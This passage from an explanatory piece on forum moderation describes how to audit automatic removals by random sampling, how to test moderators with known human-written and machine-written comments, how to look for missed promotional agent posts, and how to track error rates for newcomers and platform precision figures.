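Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, so a forum also needs to audit a random sample of the posts it removes. On the large site in the example, moderators could pick 200 of the week's 5,450 automatically removed posts at random and review them without seeing the score or the account's age. If they found that 35 should have stayed up, the estimated error rate would be about 17.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 23%, or 670 to 1,240 wrongly removed posts a week.

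The audit would take about 17 hours, compared with 454 for reviewing every flag. A hobby forum with 28 flags a week could read them all for a month. In both cases, the forum has to keep blocked posts long enough to check them, and it should restore any it blocked by mistake.

Auditors can judge fairly reliably whether a post is advertising or off topic, but like other moderators, they often can't tell who wrote it. A second opinion on authorship measures only whether two people agree, and both may have the same wrong idea of what a machine sounds like. One remedy is to mix test items into the review queue without publishing them. Half could be members' comments from before 2022 and half comments the forum generated itself. Because the forum knows who wrote each item, it can calculate each moderator's error rate and check whether review is safer than leaving posts up. It can also give moderators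 the explicit feedback that helped people improve in experiments. Mentions of old products in the old comments would make the test easier than real cases, so the forum should remove them first.

Random checks work poorly for finding missed agents. The large site publishes 94,550 unflagged posts a week, and agents wrote 500 of them. A random sample of 200 would contain about one post by an agent, and the moderator might not recognise it. Checking posts that scored just below the threshold, or accounts that praise the same brand, would find more agents for the same effort, but it wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of how many the site had missed.

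Forums should also count errors separately for newcomers and for members who have said they write in a second language. An overall false-positive rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for 90% of members and 5.5% for the other 10%. Forums should track how long held posts wait and how many hours moderators spend on reviews. The share of first-time posters who return after a removal is also worth recording, because it may fall long before anyone complains.

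Large platforms can publish some of these figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* included the company's first data on global enforcement precision, which it uses to track whether it is making fewer mistakes. Precision doesn't account for posts that a platform should have removed and didn't, and a company can raise it by acting only on the easiest cases. But Reddit's moderators would learn far more from it than from another count of removals. If Reddit published the precision of Rules Hub for each type of rule, a subreddit could use Rules Hub for the two rules that the model handles well and keep AutoModerator for the other six.
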